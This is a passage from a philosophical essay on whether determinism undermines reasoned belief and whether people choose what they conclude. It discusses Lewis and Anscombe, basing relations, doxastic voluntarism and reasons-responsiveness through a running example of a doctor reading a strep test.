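Anscombe saw that Lewis could grant this and still object. To be rational, a person must believe a conclusion *because* of a good argument, and it isn't enough that the argument exists. A complete chain of natural causes seems to leave no room for believing something for that reason. On Lewis's behalf, she compared this to a man who claims to have killed someone by an act of will, when in fact an enemy shot the victim through the heart. The bullet fully explains the death, so the man's claim fails.

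Anscombe answered that "full explanation" means different things for different questions. If someone asks her why she half-turned towards the door, she can explain that she thought she saw a friend coming in, without having observed a regular connection between two events. Likewise, people who give their reasons for a belief are not proposing a causal law, so discovering causal laws would not show that those reasons were not really theirs.

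This last reply is less convincing than the other two. People can be sincerely wrong about their reasons. A doctor might cite the test result when a colleague's confident tone was what persuaded her. Anscombe allows for such mistakes and says that people correct them by considering the matter more searchingly. But it is hard to say what the doctor would be searching for other than whatever made the difference to her belief, and that sounds like a cause.

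In the discussion, Lewis agreed that causes and grounds are different, but said that recognising a ground can *cause* a person to assent, and that assent is rational only when it comes about in this way. His rewritten chapter for a 1960 edition, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, distinguishes two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause. "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground. His staying in bed did not make him ill, but it is a reason to think he is.

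Lewis then asked how a ground could influence what someone believes. It cannot be enough that one thought logically supports another, because a person who thinks "this is glass" does not draw every conclusion that follows. The person has to *see* that the first thought supports the second. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, reports that Anscombe considered the new chapter an improvement. In 1981 she remarked that there was still no answer to Lewis's question about the connection between the grounds for a belief and its actual occurrence.

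### Causes that work through reasons

Lewis's revised account gives the determinist most of what she needs, because if seeing that the strip supports the diagnosis can cause the doctor to make it, a belief can have both a cause and a ground. Lewis tried to avoid this conclusion by adding that an act of knowing must be determined solely by the thing known. He argued that an act fully explained by other sources is not knowledge, just as a ringing in the ears is not hearing if a bad cold fully explains it.

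But a complete causal explanation can include the thing the person knows about. The explanation of why someone hears a bell starts with the bell, unless the ringing is tinnitus. Similarly, a complete explanation of the doctor's belief would include the test strip and the bacteria that turned it positive.

Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974, writing in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. He granted that a belief's causes might be chemical events unconnected to any reason for holding it. But he suggested that the causes might instead "go through" reasons, and produce a belief only to the extent that the reasons for it are good. Futility Closet's *Never Mind* reproduces the remark.

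Nozick did not say how this could happen, but the doctor's case suggests an answer. The strip is good evidence because it rarely turns positive unless the bacteria are there. That fact helped to cause her habit of trusting such strips. Researchers found that the strips usually agreed with laboratory cultures and published the results, which her teachers passed on. If the strips had turned positive at random, the results would have been different and she would have learned to ignore the strips. So the quality of the evidence did affect what she believes, though it did so years before she met this patient. This also answers much of Jordan's worry that only luck could connect the causes of a belief with its merits. The connection can fail, since researchers and teachers can be wrong, but it does not depend on luck alone.

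Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science whom Boyle and colleagues quote, concluded that because true and false beliefs both have causes, the difference between warranted and unwarranted beliefs must lie in the *kind* of cause. In his view, a person's belief is warranted when they assent to it because they are aware of supporting evidence. He added that a belief without definite causes would be arbitrary, and that we would have no reason to accept it as a correct description of the world.

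Patricia Churchland took the same side in *Is Determinism Self-Refuting?* (1981), against the neurophysiologist John Eccles. Eccles had argued that if determinism is true, a person's reasoning is merely the automatic response of a nervous system shaped by genes and conditioning. Churchland replied, in a passage that appears in Smith's *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, that determinism implies that our reasoning "is causally produced", not that we don't reason. She compared Eccles to a vitalist, someone who believes that living things contain a vital spirit. The vitalist might say that anyone who denies vital spirit must be dead, and so cannot be arguing. This assumes that only vital spirit could explain life, which is what the opponent denies. Eccles similarly assumes that only something undetermined could be reasoning.

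Smith agrees that Eccles begs the question, but thinks Churchland misdescribes her opponents. Churchland says they must show that acting for a reason is *uncaused*, but they can accept, as Jordan did, that reasoning has necessary causes, as long as they deny that those causes are sufficient. This correction is fair, and it leaves opponents of determinism with a narrower claim to defend. They have to explain why evidence can rationally change a person's mind only if there was some chance that it wouldn't.

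### The causal account of basing

Philosophers who study what it means to base a belief on a reason have their own grounds for appealing to causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), they generally think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified. Having a good reason is not enough. A doctor who has read the test strip but believes the diagnosis only because her horoscope mentioned throats has a good reason, but her belief isn't based on it. The natural explanation is that the horoscope caused her belief and the strip did not.

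On the causal account, a belief rests on evidence only if the evidence helps to cause it in the right way. If this is correct, Snyder was wrong to think that causes compete with the doctor's reasons, because a reason that played no part in causing her belief would not be her reason for holding it.

Not everyone accepts this account, and *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes two rivals. On the first, a belief is based on a reason if the reason *seems* to the believer to be a good one for holding it. On the second, roughly, a belief is based on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise it or give it up on losing that reason. Both conditions could be met in a deterministic world. A doctor in such a world can find the strip convincing and be disposed to change her mind on learning that the laboratory mixed up two patients.

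*Recent Work On The Basing Relation* treats the case of a lawyer who trusts tarot cards as one of the two standard objections to the causal account. The cards convince him that his client is innocent. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards keeps him believing it. Keith Lehrer, who invented the case, thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent, even though the good argument does not cause his belief. Many people feel instead that the lawyer still believes for a bad reason, despite having found an excellent argument. Anyone who shares that reaction has some sympathy with the causal account.

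It is harder to say what "in the right way" means, because evidence can help cause a belief that isn't based on it. Suppose the doctor whose diagnosis came from a blow to the head fell because she had read the strip and, before taking in what it meant, was hurrying to show it to a colleague. The positive strip helped cause her belief, since she wouldn't have been hurrying if it had been negative, but she doesn't hold the belief on the basis of the strip. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such chains as the most common objection to causal theories of basing.

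According to Blake-Turner, causal theories remain popular despite this problem, and their defenders have begun to appeal to dispositions to solve it. On this view, the evidence must cause the belief through the believer's general capacity to respond to evidence. When the doctor reads a strip normally, she uses a skill that she could also have used to read a faint line or a different test. The blow to her head involved no such skill, and could as easily have made her believe that the patient had gout. Philosophers have not agreed on how to make this precise. But the problem does not support indeterminism. If the blow had had only a fifty per cent chance of producing the belief, the belief would still not rest on the strip.

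### Four doctors with the same diagnosis

Causes are easier to compare when they produce the same belief. Suppose four doctors correctly conclude that a patient has strep throat, and that earlier causes determined all four conclusions.

| What produced the belief | What the doctor would have believed if the test had been negative |
|---|---|
| She read the positive strip | That the patient probably had a virus |
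| A hypnotist who had never met the patient told her it was strep | That it was strep |
| She took a drug that convinces people that everyone has strep | That it was strep |
| She guessed | That it was strep |

Only the first doctor's belief depends on the evidence. Determinism doesn't remove this difference, because all four beliefs are equally determined but depend on different things. Indeterminism wouldn't help the other doctors either. If the fourth doctor's guess came from a random event in her brain, so that she could have guessed differently with exactly the same past, her guess would be no better connected to the state of the patient's throat.

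Whether hypnosis or a drug stops a belief from depending on the evidence varies with the details of the case. If the hypnotist had read the strip, and would have suggested a virus had it been negative, the second doctor's belief would depend on the evidence, though only through the hypnotist's reading. A drug that kept a tired doctor alert might make her belief depend more closely on the strip.

The comparison is a useful test for whether a belief rests on evidence, but it is not a definition. The doctor who slipped while hurrying passes the test, because she would not have fallen if the strip had been negative, yet her belief does not rest on the strip. A belief can also fail the test and still rest on evidence. A hypnotist might be waiting outside the first doctor's office, ready to convince her that it is strep if the strip turns out negative, so that she would reach the same diagnosis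 either way. But the strip is positive, the hypnotist goes home, and she reads it exactly as she would have if he had never come. Whether her belief rests on the evidence depends on how the evidence actually produced it, and asking what would have happened otherwise is usually a good way to find out.

Fatalism would threaten the idea that a caused belief can rest on evidence, because it would make the first doctor's row in the table look like the other three. Lewis describes a common line of thought that confuses fatalism with determinism. If causes fully account for a belief, people feel, then "the belief would have had to arise whether it had grounds or not". This follows only if the grounds are not among the causes. Surveys suggest that many people confuse determinism with fatalism, which may be one reason determinism seems to leave evidence with no effect on belief.

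### What a thermometer lacks

A thermometer also passes the test. It reads 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees, and it would have read 15 if the room had been at 15. Yet nobody thinks it weighs evidence. If the determined doctor differs from a thermometer only in being more complicated, then perhaps dependence on the evidence is not what makes a belief rest on it.

Lewis made a version of this objection. He argued that natural selection could improve our responses to the environment indefinitely without turning any of them into insight. Human eyes respond to light far better than a simple organism's light-sensitive spot, but good eyesight is not knowledge of what light is. People learn that by doing experiments and drawing inferences from them. Lewis also imagined creatures that felt delight only at useful things and aversion only to dangerous ones, in exactly the right degrees.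 Such creatures might survive as well as we do without reasoning.

A. J. Ayer tried to answer the objection by pointing to calculating machines, which operate by causes and also conform to the laws of logic. Jordan replied that these machines conform because people build them to, and that nothing comparable guarantees that our own thinking does. Boyle and colleagues suggest that a determinist could explain our capacity for truth by its survival value. Lewis thought this reply circular, because moving from "useful" to "true" requires an inference, and the reliability of inference is in doubt. He is right that nobody can use reasoning to show that reasoning is reliable without already trusting it. But believers in undetermined reasoning face the same difficulty, so it does not favour them.

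A better reply is that the doctor has something the thermometer lacks, which may be a grasp of the reason. The thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but the thermometer does not represent anything *as evidence* of anything else. The doctor takes the strip to support her diagnosis and can explain why. This is what Lewis meant by seeing that one thought is a ground for another.

Another candidate is sensitivity to counter-argument. A thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high, and no argument will change the reading. If a colleague tells the doctor that this batch of strips is faulty, she becomes less confident, and if she then learns that he meant a different batch, her confidence returns. Her belief depends on the strip, on what she knows about it, and on objections she has never heard before. She can also look for objections herself by sending a second swab to the laboratory.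 This answers Jordan's charge that people whose beliefs are causally determined could never recognise their mistakes. Some philosophers regard such responsiveness to reasons as itself a kind of freedom.

Sensitivity to counter-argument doesn't require indeterminism. The doctor is sensitive to it if what she believes would depend on what she heard, and a deterministic system can respond differently to different inputs. If anything, chance would make her less sensitive. If she had only an eighty per cent chance of becoming less confident on hearing about a faulty batch, she would be a worse reasoner than if she were certain to become less confident.

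It is less obvious what grasping a reason involves, and not every belief that rests on evidence may require it. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes bar patrons who see subliminal messages that the bar sells hot pretzels and come to believe it without noticing the messages. If they respond to such messages reliably, it is plausible that they know about the pretzels and that their belief is based on something they are unaware of. Explicit reasoning seems to require more. Lewis asks how thoughts can be "about" other things, and be true or false, when most events are not about anything. How, for example, could activity in the doctor's brain be about bacteria in someone else's throat?

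Nobody has explained to everyone's satisfaction how a physical event can have a meaning at all. Making the event undetermined does not help, because a random event in the brain is no more about bacteria than a determined one. Someone could accept Lewis's argument and conclude that minds are not physical, but they would need a further argument to show that non-physical minds must be undetermined. Lewis himself wrote that knowing is *determined* by what is known.

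### Learning that upbringing caused a belief

Even if causes in general do not discredit beliefs, learning about a particular cause can be unsettling. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, and came away believing in a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. He later realised that students at Harvard tended to come away denying the distinction. He suspected that he would have denied it too if he had gone there, and he did not think that studying at Oxford was a reason to believe it.

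Anscombe ended her reply to Lewis by saying that a causal explanation of a thought counts against it only if we know that opinions with that sort of cause are always or usually unreasonable. Upbringing does not meet this condition in general, since parents and teachers pass on the multiplication tables as well as superstitions.

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because...* (2010), doubts that learning about such causes usually poses a distinctive threat, and suggests that much of the trouble comes from disagreement. In Cohen's case, the uncomfortable fact may simply be that able philosophers at Harvard had considered the same arguments and rejected his view. He could have known that without thinking about his own education. The story about Oxford makes the disagreement vivid and makes it harder for him to assume that his judgment is better than theirs.

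Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) offers a more general rule. Learning what influenced a belief should make a person less confident to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief in question.

Suppose the doctor grew up believing that antibiotics cure every sore throat, and realises she believes it only because her parents did. She knows they had no medical training and also trusted antibiotics for colds. This is a good independent reason to think they were wrong, so she should become less confident and look at the trials. She also believes that bacteria cause strep throat, because her medical school teachers said so. She might have believed something else if she had gone to a school that taught it. But that possibility alone does not give her a reason to think her teachers were wrong,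 and she has no other reason to think so.

The rule is harder to apply to someone's most basic convictions. A woman whose parents taught her that cruelty is wrong cannot easily check whether they misled her, because if she sets aside all her moral beliefs, she has nothing left to check with. Vavova argues that she has no good independent reason to think she is mistaken, and so does not need to revise her belief. Requiring an independent reason to think she is *right* would lead to scepticism about nearly everything, including the evidence of the senses.

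This may seem too lenient, since a man who grew up in a cult could also say that he has no neutral ground from which to judge his deepest convictions. But he usually has more evidence than he admits. He may know that the leaders profit from his belief, that they forbid members to read criticism, and that their last three predictions failed. These facts give him a reason to distrust his upbringing in particular. Determinism would give him no such reason, because it would apply equally to his belief that seven times eight is fifty-six.

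## Whether people choose what they conclude

Many philosophers deny that people decide what to conclude, for reasons that have little to do with determinism. On their view, the doctor does not choose to believe that her patient has strep throat when she reads the positive strip, even if she has libertarian free will. She may seem to take in the evidence and then decide to accept what it indicates. If every revision included such a decision, and a real decision required free will, nobody could revise a belief without free will. But if these philosophers are right, her change of mind includes no such decision and so cannot depend on one.

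Voluntarism about belief is the view that people can form some beliefs at will, and involuntarism is the view that they can form none that way. A single clear case of choosing a belief would refute involuntarism, but it would not show that revision depends on choice, since that dependence would require an act of will in every revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all contemporary authors reject the view that every belief is voluntary.

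### Descartes, Hobbes and Locke on assent

René Descartes came close to holding that view. In his *Meditations* (1641), he divided judgement between two faculties. The intellect perceives an idea, and the will then affirms it, denies it or holds back. This helped him to explain why people make mistakes if a good God made their minds. They go wrong by affirming things that they do not perceive clearly, when they could have held back instead. He thought that people can withhold assent from anything that is not completely certain. (Psychologists have since tested the related idea that people can understand a claim before accepting it.)

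Thomas Hobbes argued that if valid arguments prove something, or a credible report supports it, "we believe it whether we want to or not". Locke, who compared the understanding to eyesight, applied the same idea to politics. He argued that a magistrate can reasonably demand that citizens obey laws about conduct, but that if they cannot choose their religious beliefs, threatening to punish them for wrong ones achieves nothing.

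The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Descartes regarded assent to clear and distinct perceptions as free, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this is because he was a compatibilist, who thought a clear perception could determine a person's assent without making it involuntary. Locke left a little room for choice where the evidence is ambiguous. But they would probably have disagreed about the doctor. A positive strip is good evidence but not conclusive, so Descartes would have said that she could withhold her assent.

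Experience does not obviously settle whether people choose what they conclude. Descartes thought that we can observe our own freedom to withhold assent. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century English friar, thought that any honest person would observe that they cannot make themselves assent to one side of an open question by willing it.

### Alston's challenge

The question is difficult partly because "control" can mean very different things. In an influential 1988 paper, the American philosopher William Alston distinguished four kinds of control.

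| Kind of control | How it works | What it would be for a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A person does something simply by deciding to, like picturing a pine tree | Deciding to believe that a patient has strep throat, and thereby believing it |
| Non-basic immediate control | A person does something in a single act if the world cooperates, like opening a door | Opening a book at page 3 and reading the first word, so as to have a belief about what it is |
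| Long-range control | A person pursues a goal through many actions over time, like training for a marathon | Setting out to become convinced that flying is safe, by studying accident statistics for several months |
| Indirect influence | A person's actions affect the outcome, often without their intending it | Spending time with relatives who have different politics, and gradually coming round to some of their views |

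Philosophers widely agree that people have some indirect influence over their beliefs, so the dispute is mostly about direct control. Alston asked his readers to try to start believing, immediately, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. If they needed a motive, they could imagine being offered $500,000,000 to believe it. He thought that he clearly could not do it, and doubted that anyone could.

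Alston also considered claims that are not obviously false. A religious seeker may speak of "deciding" to embrace theism after long reflection. According to him, theism has come to seem more likely to her than the alternatives, and the belief follows automatically. In other cases, he thought, people don't form a belief but *accept* a claim, which means adopting it as a basis for action. A doctor who is unsure whether her patient has strep throat can accept that he does and prescribe an antibiotic while she waits for the lab results.

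Alston used this lack of control to argue that justification is not a matter of duty. If people have obligations about what to believe, and "ought" implies "can", they must have enough control over their beliefs to fulfil those obligations. Alston argued that people have neither kind of immediate control, except perhaps in special cases, and that long-range control is unreliable. He thought their indirect influence was too weak to support obligations to hold particular beliefs.

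This argument does not depend on determinism, so it is a problem for anyone who thinks that indeterminism would rescue the duty-based view. If Alston is right, then even if determinism is false and the doctor can do many different things given exactly the same past, she still cannot look at a clear positive strip, know that the test is accurate, and simply decide to believe that the patient has a virus. Lockie can avoid this problem because the duties his lazy detective neglects concern ordinary actions, such as sealing the crime scene. But on this defence, freedom matters to how people investigate, not to the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

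The challenge is vivid but limited, because it concerns a claim that every reader knows to be false and offers money, which is not evidence. Most people could not bring themselves to run over a pedestrian for a large sum either, and some philosophers, including Matthias Steup and Sharon Ryan, hold that actions and beliefs can be free even when the person could not have done otherwise. *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism* (2025), a recent reply to Alston, argues instead that people do have alternatives in belief, because they can deceive themselves and can monitor and control their own thinking. People do deceive themselves, but the ability to talk oneself out of a test result is an ability to avoid revising a belief on the evidence, and the doctor does not use it when she takes the result at face value.

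### Whether believing at will is possible at all

Alston appealed to what people find they can do, but other philosophers think the nature of belief itself prevents people from believing at will. In *Deciding to Believe* (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams contrasted believing with blushing. Most people cannot blush just by deciding to, but we can imagine someone who could. Williams thought that nobody could believe something just by deciding to, because beliefs "aim at truth".

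*Believing at Will* (Hieronymi, 2009) sets out Williams's argument that nobody can believe at will. Suppose a doctor could give herself any belief she liked, whether or not it was true, and decided to believe that her own persistent cough was harmless. If she remembered deciding this, she could no longer regard it as a belief about how things are. So each time she used this ability, she would have to be unaware of having done so. She could then never identify an occasion on which she had used it, and Williams thought she therefore could not know she had it. He also thought that anyone who could believe at will would have to know that they could.

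Barbara Winters objected that a person could have the ability to believe at will without knowing it. She defended the more modest claim that nobody can think both that they hold a belief and that neither its origin nor what now sustains it has any connection with its truth. Someone could still hold a belief they once willed, as long as they have forgotten willing it or now think they have evidence for it.

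Jonathan Bennett attacked a different step in Williams's argument by imagining a community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves to believe something because they think it would be good to believe it. They can do this only with claims that already have some supporting evidence, and they immediately forget having done it. If someone tells a Credamite later, he either rejects the story or loses the belief. Every Credamite therefore knows that he sometimes acquires beliefs at will, but never knows that he acquired a particular current belief that way. The story seems coherent, so Williams was wrong to infer that people who never notice themselves using an ability cannot know they have it. Bennett still shared Williams's conviction that belief is involuntary, and admitted that he had no better argument for it.

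The story does not refute Winters's modest claim, which bears directly on belief revision. If the doctor discovered that her diagnosis rested only on an act of will, she could not go on believing it as before, just as she could not if she learned that a hypnotist had given her the belief.

### Wanting a belief and answering a question

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, looks for a better explanation in the reasons people have for believing things. A consideration can bear on whether a belief is true or on whether it would be good to have. Suppose your life depends on testifying convincingly that a butler is innocent of murder, but you don't believe he is, and you are a terrible liar. You then have an excellent reason to want to believe in his innocence. But if this reason convinces you, you come to believe that it would be *good* to believe him innocent, without having answered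 whether he committed the murder.

Suppose you learn that the butler was abroad on the night of the murder, and you take this to settle that he is innocent. You thereby believe that he is innocent, without having to decide to believe it. Hieronymi contrasts this with action, where a person can decide to raise her arm and fail because it has suddenly gone numb, whereas nobody can settle for herself that the butler is innocent and then fail to believe it. Similarly, once the doctor takes the strip to settle that her patient has strep throat, she doesn't have to decide whether to believe it.

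People sometimes seem to acknowledge conclusive evidence without believing what it shows, as a bereaved person may for a time. Hieronymi allows that someone can believe that the available reasons show something without taking them to settle the question. It is not obvious that an act of will would solve such a person's problem.

Hieronymi replies that the Credamites are not a counterexample to this account, because they only *make themselves* believe, though with unusual ease. Someone with godlike powers might produce soup just by deciding that there should be some, but the soup would still be a product of her action and not itself something she does. The Credamite's belief is likewise a product of the Credamite's decision.

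The difference appears when a decision isn't carried out. If a person decides to make soup, we can ask her whether it is worth dirtying a pot, even if she never reaches the stove, because her decision already commits her to every part of the action. But suppose a Credamite decides to believe that his business will succeed, and the trick fails to produce the belief. We can ask why he wanted the belief, but not why he thinks the business will succeed, because he does not yet think so. His decision did not commit him to the claim's being true, so believing it was not part of the action he decided on.

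Kieran Setiya, who also thinks that people cannot believe at will, objected that this argument would imply that nobody can even *intend* to form a belief. Yet a person, he argued, can surely intend to form a certain belief next month without having thought about how to do it. Hieronymi accepts that people cannot, properly speaking, intend to believe something. They can intend to bring about the belief, as the nervous flyer does when he orders the accident statistics. Setiya would describe the flyer's plan differently, but neither philosopher thinks that the flyer can simply believe without the statistics.

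Setiya and Hieronymi also disagree about what believing is. Setiya regards a belief as a state, like being tall. Hieronymi finds this too passive, because it suggests that people relate to their beliefs as they do to finished documents on a hard drive. She considers believing an activity that people engage in for reasons. In *Epistemic agency*, Setiya (2013) argues that people believe things for reasons and that their beliefs change over time, but that they are not active in judging or inferring in any further sense. If he is right, the doctor can revise her belief on the evidence without performing any mental action when she concludes.

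Hieronymi argues that people cannot *intend* at will either, so being unable to believe at will does not show that belief is unusually unfree. Suppose that your partner is unhappy because you don't intend to marry. You would gladly form the intention to please your partner, as long as you never had to go through with the wedding. But you cannot form it for that reason, because to intend to marry you must settle whether to marry. In *Intending, believing, and supposing at will*, Shepherd holds that people sometimes do intend at will. He finds no good reason to say the same about belief, and suggests that people often *suppose* things at will instead. The doctor can suppose that the test is wrong, and consider what else might explain the fever, while still believing that the test is right.

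### When the evidence permits more than one verdict

Voluntarists can grant that nobody believes things for money. In their best cases, the evidence is good but does not compel a conclusion. Carl Ginet describes a juror who decides to believe that the defendant is guilty, a poker player who decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing, and a traveller fifty miles from home who decides to believe that she locked the front door.

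Involuntarists have to explain these familiar experiences. Alston would say that the traveller only accepts that she locked the door, and drives on as if she had. This may be true of some travellers, but if she stops worrying, tells her passengers that the door is locked and would be astonished to find it open, she seems to believe it. It is harder to tell whether she decided to believe it, or decided to stop thinking about her doubts and the belief then returned by itself.

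Roeber (2020), in *Permissive Situations and Direct Doxastic Control*, also argues from evidence that does not compel belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a person walking towards a road sign. From far away the sign is a blur, and she should withhold belief about what it says. From two feet away, she should believe that it says "Exit 15". Her evidence improves gradually as she walks, and Roeber thinks that at some point it supports believing and withholding equally well, so either would be rational. This differs from a case in which two readings of the sign are equally likely, because she should then withhold belief.

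In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Roeber argues that a person can choose what to believe when the evidence makes it reasonable either to believe something or to remain undecided. He imagines that he has sat through a murder trial and that a friend is sure Jones did it. They agree that the evidence permits either response, and Roeber feels no compulsion either way. Being intellectually courageous, he decides to believe it and thinks "Okay, Jones did it" in an attempt to give the right answer. Roeber argues that he made this judgement at will and that the judgement was itself a belief, so he believed something at will. Williams's argument does not apply to this case, because Roeber is trying to get the truth right and has good evidence.

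Kurt Sylvan has argued that evidence never leaves people the kind of choice voluntarists need. Roeber can reply that this would at most make the chosen belief irrational, since the choice only requires the person to *think* that the evidence permits both attitudes. Kieval, in *Permission to believe is not permission to believe at will*, grants that evidence can permit more than one response, but argues that a person may still be unable to believe at will. Similarly, a musical score may permit a singer to sing either of two notes even if she can reach only one.

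The argument also depends on treating a judgement as a belief. Many philosophers regard a judgement as a passing mental act that may not produce a lasting belief. Roeber claims only to have shown that involuntarists cannot take this view for granted, not to have refuted it.

Suppose he is right that he chose his conclusion. His credence that Jones is guilty may have been 0.9 when the trial ended and still 0.9 after he thought "Okay, Jones did it". In that case, the evidence settled how confident he was, and he chose only whether to treat the question as closed. If the decision instead raised his credence to 0.95, the increase would not reflect anything he had learned about Jones. Either way, he could respond to the evidence he heard in court without choosing anything.

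Balanced cases are probably uncommon, too. A faint line on a test strip might give the doctor a balanced case, but a clear line would not. Even in balanced cases, choosing a belief need not require free will. Roeber says someone does something at will if they decide to do it and that intention directly causes them to do it. He leaves out whether they were free to decide otherwise, so that the question does not depend on the free will debate. By this definition, a juror in a deterministic world could choose a verdict at will.

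### Reisner's number display

A person may be able to be certain of believing something true even where evidence cannot help. In *Leaps of Knowledge*, Reisner (2013) imagines a psychology experiment in which Alice watches a display connected to a flawless mind-reading machine. She has to predict which number will appear in twenty seconds, and the machine calculates that number from her prediction. If she believes it will be *n*, and *n* is zero or more, the display will show *n*/2 + 1. If *n* is negative, it will show *n*/2 − 1. If she has no belief about the number, it will show 16. Whenever she changes her mind, the twenty seconds start again. Alice knows these rules.

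Suppose she believes the number will be 100. She can work out that the display will then show 51, so she changes her prediction to 51. But then the display will show 26.5, and believing that would make it 14.25. Having no belief does not help, because she knows that the display would then show 16. Believing that would make it 9, then 5.5, and so on. Each revision halves the distance between her prediction and 2, but she never reaches 2.

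A prediction is stable only if the machine returns the same number. For numbers that are zero or more, this requires *n* = *n*/2 + 1, so *n* = 2. For negative numbers, it requires *n* = *n*/2 − 1, so *n* = −2. If Alice believes that the number will be 2 or −2, she will be right. Any other prediction will be false.

Her evidence doesn't favour 2 over −2. She knows that the number will be 2 *if* she believes it will, but she has no evidence that she will believe it, and the same is true of −2. Reisner compares her to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. If she could choose her beliefs, she could pick either number and be right. She could also choose to believe −2 for a prize, if the experimenter offered one, without risking error.

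This example is a problem for the idea that choosing a belief must conflict with its aim at truth. Alice could remember that she had chosen to believe in 2 and still regard her belief as true, because choosing it made it true. But the example does not show that people can choose their beliefs, since someone in Alice's position might just find herself thinking of 2. Reisner assumes for the sake of argument that people can choose some beliefs, and regards whether they really can as an empirical question.

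The ability he describes is also very narrow. He imagines Robert, who has an illness from which patients recover only if they believe that they will. Robert has no opinion about his recovery when his doctor explains this. He knows that patients with no opinion never recover, so he concludes that he will not, and this belief is stable too, since it also prevents recovery. He would be right if he believed that he would recover, but his evidence already supports the opposite. The limited ability that Alice would need does not cover his case, and he may need a hypnotist to make him believe that he will recover. Most beliefs leave even less room for choice than Robert's because they do not affect what they are about, as when a doctor believes that there are bacteria in a patient's throat.

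### What remains open to choice

Both sides agree that people can choose to look for evidence. Hieronymi gives the example of someone who cannot sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home safely through a storm. Her wish to sleep is a good reason to telephone them, and to keep trying if the line is busy, but it is not a reason to conclude that they are safe. Her conclusion has to depend on whether they answer and what they say. She would not need to call if she could choose her conclusion as freely as she chose to telephone.

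People also have some influence over what they conclude because they can direct their attention. Brian Weatherson describes Mark, who sees a carton in the fridge and concludes that there is orange juice. His housemate has put the carton back empty, and Mark is annoyed with himself for not considering this, since it happens often in his house. Weatherson counts the belief as voluntary because Mark could have stopped to consider that possibility and withheld judgement. An involuntarist can accept the story but deny that the belief was voluntary, on the grounds that Mark could have chosen to think about empty cartons, but his confidence would then have fallen without any further choice.

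Whether people can suspend judgement at will is more controversial. Descartes considered suspending judgement the clearest example of intellectual freedom. Danny Frederick goes further and argues that, because no evidence is completely decisive, people can normally suspend any belief they are aware of by raising a doubt, and can restore it by dismissing the doubt. Anthony Booth holds that if people cannot believe at will, they cannot suspend judgement at will either. Holcot thought that when the evidence leaves a question open, a person has no choice but to suspend judgement.

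Some of this disagreement comes from failing to distinguish choosing to keep an inquiry open from choosing how confident to be in the meantime. The doctor can put off recording a diagnosis, send a second swab to the laboratory and remind herself that tests are sometimes wrong. All of this is up to her in whatever way her other actions are. But if the line on the strip is clear and she knows of no problem with the test, she may be unable to stop thinking that the patient probably has strep throat.

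## What kind of freedom responding to reasons involves

A doctor may be unable to help believing a clear test result, just as a patient with a paranoid delusion cannot help believing that the nurses are poisoning him. But the doctor would drop her belief if she learned that the laboratory had mixed up two samples, while no evidence would change the patient's mind. Many philosophers think that the doctor has a kind of freedom that the patient lacks, which they explain as reasons-responsiveness, a disposition to recognise reasons and to change one's belief or action when the reasons change.

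### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of reasons-responsiveness in 1998, as part of a theory of moral responsibility. They divided reasons-responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Someone who is insane may act efficiently on the reasons he thinks he has but lack receptivity, because he can't tell what reasons he really has. A compulsive hand-washer may know that she has no good reason to wash her hands for the hundredth time that day, but wash them anyway because she lacks reactivity.

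In *Attitudinal Control*, McHugh applies both parts to belief. He holds that a person is responsible for a belief only if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that is receptive and reactive to evidence. Such mechanisms include perception, memory and reasoning. To test whether a mechanism is responsive, we imagine it operating when the evidence is different and ask whether the person would notice the difference and change their belief to match.

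The account holds the mechanism fixed because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, in which someone is ready to interfere but never needs to. The hypnotist who waited outside the doctor's office in case the strip was negative is in this position. If he had stepped in, hypnosis would have produced her belief, so we can't use that possibility to judge how well she reads strips. The account therefore handles a case where the simpler test of asking what she would otherwise have believed fails. However, it is not always obvious when two beliefs come from the same mechanism.

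Suppose that some doctors in a deterministic world believe a new antibiotic is safe, and a large trial then finds that it damages the liver. The first doctor reads the trial and changes her mind. The second has a delusion that a rival company is persecuting her, and takes the trial as further proof of the plot. She fails to recognise the trial as a reason to change her mind. The third sincerely says that the trial has convinced him, but he still expects his patients to be fine and never checks their livers. He recognises this reason, but his underlying belief doesn't react to it. McHugh describes repressed beliefs and some disavowed prejudices this way.

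The fourth doctor attended the manufacturer's training courses, which taught him to dismiss any study the company had not paid for. He is harder to classify, because he would change his mind if the company's own trial found liver damage. Levy (2018), in *Believing in Compatibilism*, treats control as a matter of degree, which suits this case. People have more control when they can recognise more kinds of reason and respond to smaller differences in the strength of those reasons. A novice driver has some control over a car, but a professional has more, because he notices more changes in the road and adjusts more precisely. Likewise, the indoctrinated doctor has some control over his belief, but much less than the doctor who simply read the trial.

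Earlier causes fixed what all four doctors believe. The first doctor still passes the test, because passing depends on what she would have believed if the evidence had been different. This is the conditional sense of being able to do otherwise. Levy points out that incompatibilists can also accept this account of control, as long as they deny that such control is enough for free will or moral responsibility.

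### Whether beliefs are free in the way that actions are

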